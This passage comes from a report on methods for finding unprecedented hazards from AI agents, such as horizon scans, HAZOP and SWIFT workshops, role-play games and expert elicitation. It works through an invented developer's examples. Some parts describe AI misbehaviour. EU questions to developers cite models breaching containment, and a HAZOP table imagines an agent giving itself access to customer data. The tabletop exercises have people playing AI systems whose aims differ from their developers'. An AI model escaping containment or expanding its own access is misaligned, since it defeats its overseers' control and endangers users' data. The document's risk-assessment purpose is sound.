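*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, which concentrates on health technology, states that horizon scanning has no standard reporting guidance. An auditor therefore has no agreed template to check a company's records against. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's food risk assessment agency, offers a practical example.

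*Horizon Scanning Report 2nd Semester of 2025* (Bottex and Maggiore, 2025) sorts 12 signals by status. EFSA had already dealt with six, was still analysing two and had decided not to pursue four. The report also lists 13 outside publications that EFSA reviewed, so a reader can match some signals to a likely source. One is an article on the technology site Singularity Hub about AI-designed proteins that could evade biosecurity software. The matching signal was still under analysis, and the report notes that there is no method for evaluating the risk of a sequence that resembles nothing in existing databases.

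An auditor would want to know why the four signals were dropped, and who made each decision and when, but the list doesn't include this. The six closed signals are under a heading that says EFSA has taken action, which is doubtful for one of them, contaminants from warfare. According to the notes, radioactive contamination is outside EFSA's remit and assessing chemical contaminants would be ordinary work. Those may be good reasons for doing nothing new, but EFSA should then record that it decided no action was needed. To its credit, EFSA presented the list to its advisory forum and invited comments on how it had classified the signals.

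### Scans and forecasts in AI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes some of the information a horizon scan can use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The institute also says it will keep scanning the horizon to choose its research priorities. However, the report covers trends that testers have already measured, and a horizon scan should also pick up things nobody has measured yet.

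EU bodies can supply signals too. The AI Act's scientific panel is a group of independent experts whose job is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), the panel contributed to questions that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result. Any developer about to run hundreds of unattended agents should include those incidents in its own scan.

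The companies that signed the EU Code are also working on forecasts through a Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission runs. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, in 2026. Participants discussed how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher capability levels that could pose systemic risks. They considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, updating it regularly and using it in risk assessments. The methods need further work.

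These forecasts would help a company decide how urgently to prepare for a hazard already in its register. They are much less likely to add a new one, because forecasters must name a capability before estimating when it will arrive. The taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July, came closer to horizon scanning. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments. That information could include behaviour that nobody thought to forecast.

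### From a preprint to a candidate hazard

The invented developer scans once a quarter, and one scan yields eight candidate hazards. One comes from an invented preprint, a research paper posted before peer review. In the preprint's experiment, a small group of AI agents shared a queue for computing time and could see one another's job settings. One agent marked its work "urgent" and finished sooner. The others copied it until nearly every job was marked urgent and the label became meaningless.

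| Stage | What happens | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An engineer submits the preprint. | The source, the date, the engineer's name and a short description |
| Filtering | A colleague wants to merge it with a register entry on computing costs. The organiser refuses, because the harm might be different. | The proposed merger and the reason for refusing it |
| Scoring | Most people rate it implausible, since the experiment was small. The engineer who runs the company's job queue rates it highly plausible. | Each person's scores for novelty, plausibility and impact |
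| Discussion | The queue engineer explains that the company's agents can set their own priorities, and that backups and security updates wait in the same queue. | The new information and the revised scores |
| Handover | The group passes it on as a candidate hazard. | The person who must decide on it, and a deadline |

The candidate hazard now reads: "Agents copy one another's use of the 'urgent' label until backups and security updates wait behind routine work." This is much more useful than "agents may compete for resources", which is roughly what the scan would have produced from the preprint alone. The scan worked because someone who knew how this company runs its backups read about an experiment by outside researchers, who could not have known this.

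### How scans fail

The easiest failure to detect is a scan that repeats last year's list. *Horizon scanning* is meant to find issues at the margins of current thinking, and *Trouble on the horizon* points out that surveys of hot topics do not count. If an organiser asks staff what worries them about AI, the staff will probably name whatever has been in the news. An auditor can compare successive lists, but some repetition is legitimate, because a hazard can become more likely or more serious. The conservation scans allow for this by accepting issues whose impact has changed significantly. A company could let a signal back onto the list only if someone attaches evidence that has appeared since the last scan.

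A scan can also collect excellent signals that nobody has to act on. A typical symptom is a newsletter on emerging risks that goes to everyone, with nobody assigned to respond. Even when signals go to a formal recipient, it can be hard to find out what happened to them. In England, a scanning centre notifies the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) of new health technologies that NICE may need to appraise. To trace what became of these technologies, Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, had to combine Google searches, NICE's website, a spreadsheet of its decisions and questions to its staff. A company can avoid this by giving each signal a permanent number and, before the scan begins, naming the person who must respond.

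The third failure is harder to see, because it comes from careful scoring. Suppose nine people score a signal out of 1,000. Seven have never heard of anything like it and give it 200, while the two who understand it give it 900. The mean is about 356, but the median is 200, the same as if all nine had given it 200. Sutherland's group switched from means to medians to reduce bias. A median does stop one enthusiast from pushing a pet issue onto the list, but in a search for unprecedented hazards, that enthusiast may be the only person who has understood the problem.

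Better ways of combining experts' scores can help, but the simplest remedy is the rescue rule from the 2026 conservation scan. Anyone who thinks a low-ranked signal is important enough to discuss should be able to raise it and explain why. An auditor can look for rejected signals with widely differing scores and ask whether the high scorers got to make their case.

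## Scenario workshops and role-play exercises

A horizon scan can show that something is possible without showing how it could harm a particular company. In a scenario workshop, people work out the steps that could lead from the possibility to the harm. They can start with a system and ask how each part might go wrong, or start with a catastrophe and trace its causes. They can also act as companies, governments or AI systems and respond to one another's moves.

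The choice of exercise depends on what the company wants to know. Guided what-if questions suit a specific piece of software or a permission. Working backward is better when the company already fears a particular disaster and wants to know whether its controls would prevent it. Role-play helps when the outcome depends on people's decisions under pressure.

### Guided what-if sessions

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the best-known method of this type. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, the chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s because the quality of its safety reviews depended too heavily on who took part. The rest of the chemical industry adopted it after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

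A HAZOP team divides a system into parts and writes down what each part is meant to do. It applies prompt words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part. If a combination describes something that could realistically happen, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether to recommend anything further. The ministry's example is a tanker refuelling a ship at sea, where the team uses "no flow" to identify a closed valve that starves the pump of fuel, and "reverse flow" to identify fuel siphoning back out when someone disconnects the hose.

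Engineers have since adapted the method to software. *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases* (Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2015) lists 11 prompt words, four of which ("early", "late", "before" and "after") concern timing.

SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, is quicker because it examines whole systems or subsystems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* recommends a team of four to eight, including people who operate the system. The team takes one category at a time, such as maintenance or emergency operations, and asks as many "what if" questions as it can before answering any. When ideas run out, the leader uses a checklist to prompt more. The team then answers the questions, and a recorder logs the consequences, safeguards and recommendations for each.

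The ministry gives inconsistent advice on the checklist, telling the leader to circulate it before the first session but also saying that the experts shouldn't receive it. Withholding it seems better in a search for unprecedented hazards, because people who have just read a list of known problems will tend to repeat them.

The ministry suggests switching from SWIFT to HAZOP for parts of a system that are very complex or could cause severe harm. The invented developer does this for one function, the agents' permission to change code that many of its systems share. The team first writes down the intended behaviour: an agent changes shared code to complete its assigned task, after the change has passed its tests. Three of the prompt words produce these entries:

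| Prompt word | What if... | Possible harm | Why the existing safeguard may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | agents make hundreds of changes in an hour? | Changes that are harmless separately combine to lock staff out of several systems. | The company tests each change on its own. |
| Late | a change waits two days before taking effect? | It overwrites a security fix made in the meantime and reopens the hole. | The tests ran before the fix existed. |
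| Other than | an agent changes something other than program code? | The shared files include the agents' access settings, so an agent gives itself access to customer data. | The tests check whether the software works, not who has gained access. |

These hazards need different remedies. Testing changes in batches would help with the first, but it would not stop an agent from editing its own access settings.

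The team didn't need a record of past incidents to find any of them, only a clear statement of what the permission was for. The need for such a statement is also the method's main limit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI can strain techniques designed for bounded, predictable systems. A company can say what a permission is for, but it can't write down how a general-purpose model should behave in every situation. Prompt words are therefore likely to work better on a deployment than on the model itself. HAZOP also concentrates on single failures, so a team can miss harm that requires several things to go wrong together.

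### Working backward from a catastrophe

A backward workshop is better at finding such combinations. The team chooses a harm and asks what must have happened immediately before it, then repeats the question for each answer until it reaches conditions the company can change.

Teams usually draw the result. A fishbone diagram groups possible causes along lines leading to the event. A fault tree also shows whether one cause is enough or several must coincide. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers follow the nuclear and aviation industries, which combine fault trees with event trees that trace consequences forward. A bow-tie diagram shows both causes and consequences. The NHS Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024) puts hazards on the left, the adverse event in the middle and its consequences on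 the right.

Suppose the invented developer starts from the permanent loss of its customers' data. This happens only if something destroys the live data and the backups are unusable. If each failure has a 1% chance in a given year and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But the team discovers that one agent account can delete the live data and the backups. If misuse of that account caused only a tenth of the live-data losses, and destroyed the backups each time, the chance of losing everything would be at least one in 1,000. The probabilities are invented, but the shared account is a real weakness in the example, so the team records it as a candidate hazard.

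A backward workshop traces a few reasons for a failure to their origins, whereas a pre-mortem collects many reasons. A backward workshop can reveal new routes to a harm, but someone has to name the harm first, perhaps in a workshop like those Meta has promised.

Backward analysis also works poorly when people keep reacting to one another. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who considered fishbone diagrams useful under high uncertainty but unsuitable for problems such as competition between companies.

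### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, the organiser gives each team a role, some goals and perhaps information that the others lack. Facilitators describe the opening situation. The teams choose their actions, the facilitators decide the results, and another round begins. After the game, participants discuss which decisions led to harm. This discussion is the most important part for a risk register, because someone has to turn the events of the game into hazards that the company could face.

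Intelligence Rising is among the best-documented AI exercises. Its players represent governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, lasting almost 200 hours in total. In these games, companies generally raced one another, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players very often stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Races often ended with the losing side using military action to stop the winner from deploying its system.

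These patterns are weak evidence of what would really happen. The designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The findings also come from the three lead facilitators' reflections, although an independent specialist collected those reflections through a structured procedure. The game is more useful as a source of questions. After seeing how often players steal models, for example, a developer might ask what a thief could do with the credentials of several hundred coding agents.

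The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In its exercises, someone plays the AI systems, which makes the group consider what an AI might do if its aims differed from its developer's. People can easily overlook this when they play only humans. Still, the player may give the AI human motives that a real system wouldn't have, so a company should treat any resulting hazard as something to test.

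In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, highly capable AI is unpredictable, and in another, AI disappoints its users. Workshop organisers can use scenarios like these instead of inventing their own, but a company still has to work out what each would mean for its own systems.

The invented developer needs a smaller exercise, so it stages a night-time emergency in which one person plays the agents and others play the engineer on duty and a senior manager. The engineer waits for permission to stop the agents, while the manager assumes the engineer already has it. Nobody had noticed this ambiguity because the written procedure names both of them.

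The workshop adds ten candidate hazards to the developer's list, including the three in the table, the account that can delete backups, and the confusion over who can stop the agents.

### What hazard workshops find and miss

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested how closely two teams' lists of hazards would agree. They studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks and had the same facilitators. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, and the other spent six hours, including lunch, on HFMEA, a healthcare method in which a team asks how each step could fail and rates the failures.

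The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list and 33 had no match. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The SWIFT group had partly identified five of these and fully identified none.

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards exist, using a method biologists developed to count animals. If one team finds *n*₁ hazards, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is about *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula, counting partial matches as half, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two groups had found about 110 different risks between them, so both would have missed about 80.

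Even that estimate may be too low, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards, the overlap will be large and the estimated total too small. The formula also can't count hazards that neither team could have thought of, so no one should take its result as assurance that a company has found all its unprecedented hazards.

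Both groups also missed problems that earlier investigations had found, especially poor communication with family doctors and other health services. The diagram showed only tasks under the service's own control. The HFMEA group did bring up patients' understanding of their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure and never added it to the final list. A diagram of an AI developer's infrastructure could lead to similar omissions if it left out the company's cloud supplier or the public software its agents install.

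The study is less convincing on which method is better. Potts and colleagues write that only HFMEA participants thought their workshop had identified new hazards, but in their own table, all five SWIFT participants thought so, as did four of the five HFMEA participants. The HFMEA group also had much more time.

More time may improve agreement between teams. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Halfway through the assessment, one had found 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. By the end they had found 40 and 41, with 35 in common. For the final lists, the formula gives an estimated total of about 47 hazards, of which each contractor had found at least 85%. Each group in Potts's study had found about 30% to 40% of the estimated total.

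Each contractor spent about 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification. They could also draw on experience of similar projects, which helps less with unprecedented hazards. Part of the improvement may be due to how the lists were compared, because a different safety auditor matched them the second time. The contractors agreed on severity for only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and in two cases one rated a hazard negligible while the other rated it catastrophic. Some of these differences had good explanations, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

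Another way to test a method is to ask whether it would have caught the causes of real accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, did this for HAZOP and three other methods, using 51 incidents from Finnish process plants and 18 from a database. They judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors overall, but only 33% of those involving management and information. The lower figure is discouraging for work on AI agents, whose hazards often involve bad information or unclear responsibility. The true figures could be lower still, because the test was hypothetical and the judges knew what had gone wrong.

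Prompt words do seem to help. Jurkiewicz and colleagues asked software students and professionals to read descriptions of how a system should work and list events that could interrupt it. Everyone worked alone for an hour, either with the prompt words or without a set method. The table shows the average results for the 18 students and the 64 professionals whose answers the researchers analysed:

| Group | Share of known events found with prompts | Share found without prompts | Steps reviewed per minute with prompts | Steps reviewed per minute without prompts |
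|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 17% | 0.64 | 2.23 |
| Professionals | 19% | 15% | 1.04 | 1.77 |

The known events were only those that at least one participant had found, so even 26% probably overstates how well the method works. The events also were not hazards in the usual sense. The researchers excluded many technical failures, timeouts and clashes between simultaneous changes, because these belonged in a different kind of document.

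The prompt word "no" accounted for nearly half of the accepted events, while "late" and "after" together produced only about 4%. But those two timing words produced about 16% of the excluded valid events. A company with hundreds of agents changing the same code should therefore be slow to drop a prompt word just because it rarely produced anything in this experiment.

Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods together, but few teams seem to do so. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, and 49 of them used only one method.

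Working through a scenario can also distort people's judgement of how likely it is. In 1982 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the story more believable.

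Scenarios can also make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. The two findings are compatible because considering several futures can widen someone's range while one vivid story still seems too likely. Probabilities should therefore be rated after the workshop, preferably by people who didn't help develop the story.

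To judge how thorough a workshop was, an auditor needs to see the questions that revealed no hazards as well as the hazards it found. This is difficult with SWIFT, which the ministry concedes has no formal structure against which to check for oversights. HAZOP has such a structure, but teams don't always record how they worked through it. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators and found that some recorded an entry for every prompt word, while others recorded only items that required action. With the shorter record, an auditor can't tell whether the team considered the prompt word "late" and found nothing or skipped it.

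### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Even a workshop that finds the right problems can have little effect. In February 2016, English health officials held Exercise Alice, which was based on an imagined large outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They discussed protective equipment, contact tracing and the choice between quarantine and self-isolation, all of which became urgent when another coronavirus reached the UK four years later.

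In the much larger Exercise Cygnus that October, about 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the UK's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and set out 22 detailed lessons.

The government created a board to improve its readiness, but preparations for a possible no-deal Brexit then diverted staff and interrupted the work. By June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, officials considered only eight of the 22 lessons fully addressed.

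The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had not learned sufficiently from past exercises and had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 pandemic strategy was about influenza. Officials had reason to question that focus after Exercise Alice, but they never updated the strategy.

The Inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each major exercise within three months, and within six months an action plan stating what they will do and who is responsible. A company could set itself the same deadlines without publishing anything, and an auditor could then check whether it followed its plan. If the invented developer's action plan is for an engineer to move the agents' access settings out of the shared code by March, the auditor can check in April whether the settings have moved.

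## Structured expert elicitation

A company that finds an unprecedented hazard still has to rate it, but has no past cases to count, so it usually relies on experts' judgement. Asking several experts together in a room is the simplest method, but their answers then depend heavily on who speaks first and who is most senior. The experts may also be answering different questions without realising it. For example, one might estimate the chance of an accident this year, while another estimates the chance that it ever happens.

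Structured expert elicitation reduces these problems. The organiser sets the wording of each question and the method for combining answers beforehand, and has each expert commit to an answer before hearing the others' answers.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The anonymity protects junior experts, as unsigned slips do in a pre-mortem. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months.

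In the *IDEA* protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert looks into the question and makes a private estimate. The group discusses the differences, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

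Experts using IDEA give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The last number matters because people mean different things by "plausible". One expert might expect the range to contain the truth half the time, and another nine times in ten.

In the *Sheffield method*, a group meets face to face and produces a single probability distribution. EFSA used it in *Health and welfare of rabbits farmed in different production systems* because there was too little scientific literature to supply the numbers. Group members first write down their own judgements, then compare and discuss them. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer of the whole discussion would believe, and the group agrees on an answer. This lets people accept a joint answer without giving up their own views. But the joint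 distribution can hide a well-founded minority view, so the organiser should keep the private judgements too.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, devised a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. In his *classical model*, experts also answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. An expert usually answers each one with three values, and the truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the highest.

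These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's record fits that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. For *N* questions, the organiser calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

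where *s* is the share of true answers in each bin and *p* is the share that should be there. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. Here are the scores for three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
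| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, but these are not much use, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. It compares an expert's answers with a flat distribution over all the values the panel considered, plus a margin. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weight more than information does. The somewhat overconfident expert in the table would need an information score ten times the first expert's to get the same weight.

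The evidence for these weights is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. However, the comparison scored methods by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets the weights, so it may have favoured them. Performance weights scored highest of the three methods in only 27 cases, and in most of the others the best-scoring expert alone must have done at least as well.

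Calleo found in simulations that optimised weights performed little better than equal weights. The calibration score treats seed questions as independent, which they often aren't. If ten questions ask about the same indicator in ten regions, one unusual year can make a good expert look wrong ten times. In the worst simulation, the standard score rejected 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo's main estimates suggest that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

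Equal weights avoid these problems. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that they also remove the weights as a source of uncertainty. They are probably the better default for unprecedented hazards, because nobody can write seed questions about a kind of event that has never happened. A developer could ask how often its agents failed in past tests, but an expert who does well on those questions may still be poor at judging a new kind of failure. Seed questions are still useful for showing experts how overconfident they are before they start.

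### The MIT Delphi study

All these procedures start with a question somebody has already written. A panel can rate the hazards on a list or add new ones to it. A company can easily pass off rating as adding, because both produce a long report of experts' views on AI risk.

The MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), only rated risks, all 24 of which came from an existing classification that researchers had built from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

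On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers are alarming, but they are less reliable than the study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests. The page states that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, but the paper explains that the figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Some experts nominated themselves, and people worried about a risk may be more likely to volunteer to rate it. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030,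 though for far worse catastrophes.

The study is also inconsistent about what counts as consensus. Experts rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. According to the main text, they reached consensus on a rating only if more than 60% chose the median answer, but the threshold is 50% in the supplement. An auditor would want a company to explain a discrepancy like this, because changing the rule after seeing the answers could create or remove a consensus.

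The experts rated the same 24 risks in every round, so adding more experts or rounds could not have revealed a 25th. The researchers chose the classification partly to cover the full range of risks, but a classification built from published frameworks can at best cover what people have already published.

The answer form can be limiting too. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten types of harm on the severity scale applied to AI systems. Experts struggled to answer, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

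The categories may have been broad enough to include hazards nobody has described. "Multi-agent risks", for instance, covered failures that cascade from one agent to another. But the invented developer couldn't learn from a rating for the whole category that a false note in a shared file could make it lose its backups. The company could use the study to decide where to search hardest, but not as evidence that it had searched.

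### Letting experts add hazards

A Delphi study can find hazards if its first round is open. The organiser asks the experts something like "What could these agents do that would cause serious harm, and how?" The organiser should not show them any list of hazards, including the existing register, until that round is over, just as a SWIFT facilitator holds back the checklist at first. The organiser then merges duplicate answers and sends the list to the experts, who add to it and rate it in later rounds.

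A *nominal group* does much the same in one meeting. As in a pre-mortem, people first write down ideas silently and read them out in turn, but they don't have to assume a plan has failed. They then discuss the ideas and vote privately. A hazard that only one person understands can get few votes, just as it can get a low median score in a horizon scan, so it is safer to use votes to decide what to discuss first and to send every item forward as a candidate hazard.

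EFSA has long used networks of experts to find emerging risks in food. *Emerging risks identification on food and feed* (Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the main strength of EFSA's procedure, but adds that the procedure has concentrated on single issues over the short to medium term. A panel on AI agents could easily have the same narrow focus, as HAZOP does. An open round also can't reveal a hazard that none of the experts can imagine.

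### Three estimates and one reason

The invented developer asks a small panel to find hazards as well as rate them, and the panel adds five candidate hazards. Four come from an open first round. In one, hundreds of agents retry their failed jobs at the same moment after an outage and bring down the recovering systems. The expert who suggests it once worked on payment networks and saw similar failures there.

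The fifth emerges while the panel is rating a hazard from the pre-mortem. Three experts estimate the chance that, within a year, agents will act on a false note in their shared file and destroy data that the company can't restore. Their answers are 2%, 5% and 30%. The organiser could combine them in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the estimates and divide by three. | 12.3% |
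| Median | Take the middle estimate. | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiply the three odds, take the cube root and turn the result back into a probability. | 7.2% |

For the last method, the odds are about 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is 0.0772, and 0.0772/1.0772 is 7.2%.

Suppose the company requires a new control for any hazard rated above 10%. Of the three methods, only the mean would trigger that rule. Anyone who chooses the formula after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the outcome, so the company should settle on a formula first.

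No formula is best in every case. A single high estimate can raise the mean a lot. The median doesn't reflect how high that estimate is, and would still be 5% if the third expert had said 90%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to estimates near zero, and would drop from 7.2% to 1.3% if the first expert had said 0.01%.

The reason for the 30% is more useful than any of these averages. The third expert has read the program that condenses the agents' notes each night and knows that it removes words such as "probably" and "unconfirmed", so a guess that an agent writes in the evening reads as a fact by morning. The other two experts had assumed the notes stayed as written.

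The company can check this in an afternoon. If the third expert is right, the other two should raise their estimates. If not, the third should lower the 30% estimate. "7.2%" would be a poor register entry because nobody on the panel believes it and it doesn't show that there is something to check. A better entry would be "2% to 30%. The highest estimate assumes that the nightly summary turns guesses into facts. An engineer will test this before launch." The summary program also becomes the fifth candidate hazard, since it could corrupt notes on any subject.

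If the third expert had done badly on the seed questions, Cooke's method might have given the 30% no weight, which would have hidden the problem completely.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI has used expert elicitation to quantify the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

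An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the step before. Modest help with every step can therefore make a large difference. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time.

The team first estimated each quantity for attackers without useful AI, mainly from historical data. Experts then used the IDEA protocol to estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly difficult test problems. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates for a single model, with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight models, a language model playing five security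 experts supplied the estimates.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the problems they report in the experts' answers support that advice. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should generally have given wider ranges, but some barely did. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps because the expert overlooked that figure.

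The simulated experts' probabilities for the ransomware model were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases the human experts' figures implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figures did.

Narrow questions show exactly where experts disagree. But experts might agree on every one and still reject the way the organiser multiplies the answers. They might expect, for example, that attackers would launch many more attacks once AI made them profitable, or that victims would improve their defences. It would be sensible to ask the same experts for the total as well, and to look into any large difference between their figure and the organiser's.

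The team favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past, so the models are not a way to find unprecedented hazards. The team acknowledges that entirely novel threats would need a different approach.

### Panels of simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz go further and use language models as the facilitator as well as the experts. Five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, make estimates, read an anonymous summary of the panel's reasoning and estimate again. A company could repeat this at little cost whenever its evidence changed.

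The personas' answers are hard to check. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and asked the personas to predict it from other agents' scores and from descriptions of the agents and the test. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predictions and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three sets of tests. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for predicting the average of the other scores. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, which suggests that the personas were using the information rather than just guessing from the pattern of numbers.

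The personas were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. The accuracy test used a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show whether exchanging reasons, the main feature of Delphi, makes the answers more accurate.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI was to develop working malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one of them. That close match is encouraging for simulated panels, but the gap between the human panels shows how much a panel's answer can depend on who is on it.

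None of this is good evidence about hazards with no known answer. A missing score can be predicted from a table of similar scores, but no such table exists for an unprecedented hazard. On one set of tests, the error was largest when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the personas could see. Simulated and human panels also disagreed most about distant dates and open-ended quantities. Newer models may extrapolate better, but someone would have to test that.

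Lorenz and Fritz recommend the method for estimating specified quantities from supplied evidence, so it is suited to rating hazards rather than finding them. It could also be a cheap way to test questions before experts see them.

### Leading questions, false consensus and friendly panels

One of Lorenz and Fritz's questions shows how easily wording can distort an answer. They wanted to know how much ransomware victims pay when they do pay. The briefing gave the average payment as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. Four of the five personas on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When the researchers clarified the question, the estimates moved close to those of human experts.

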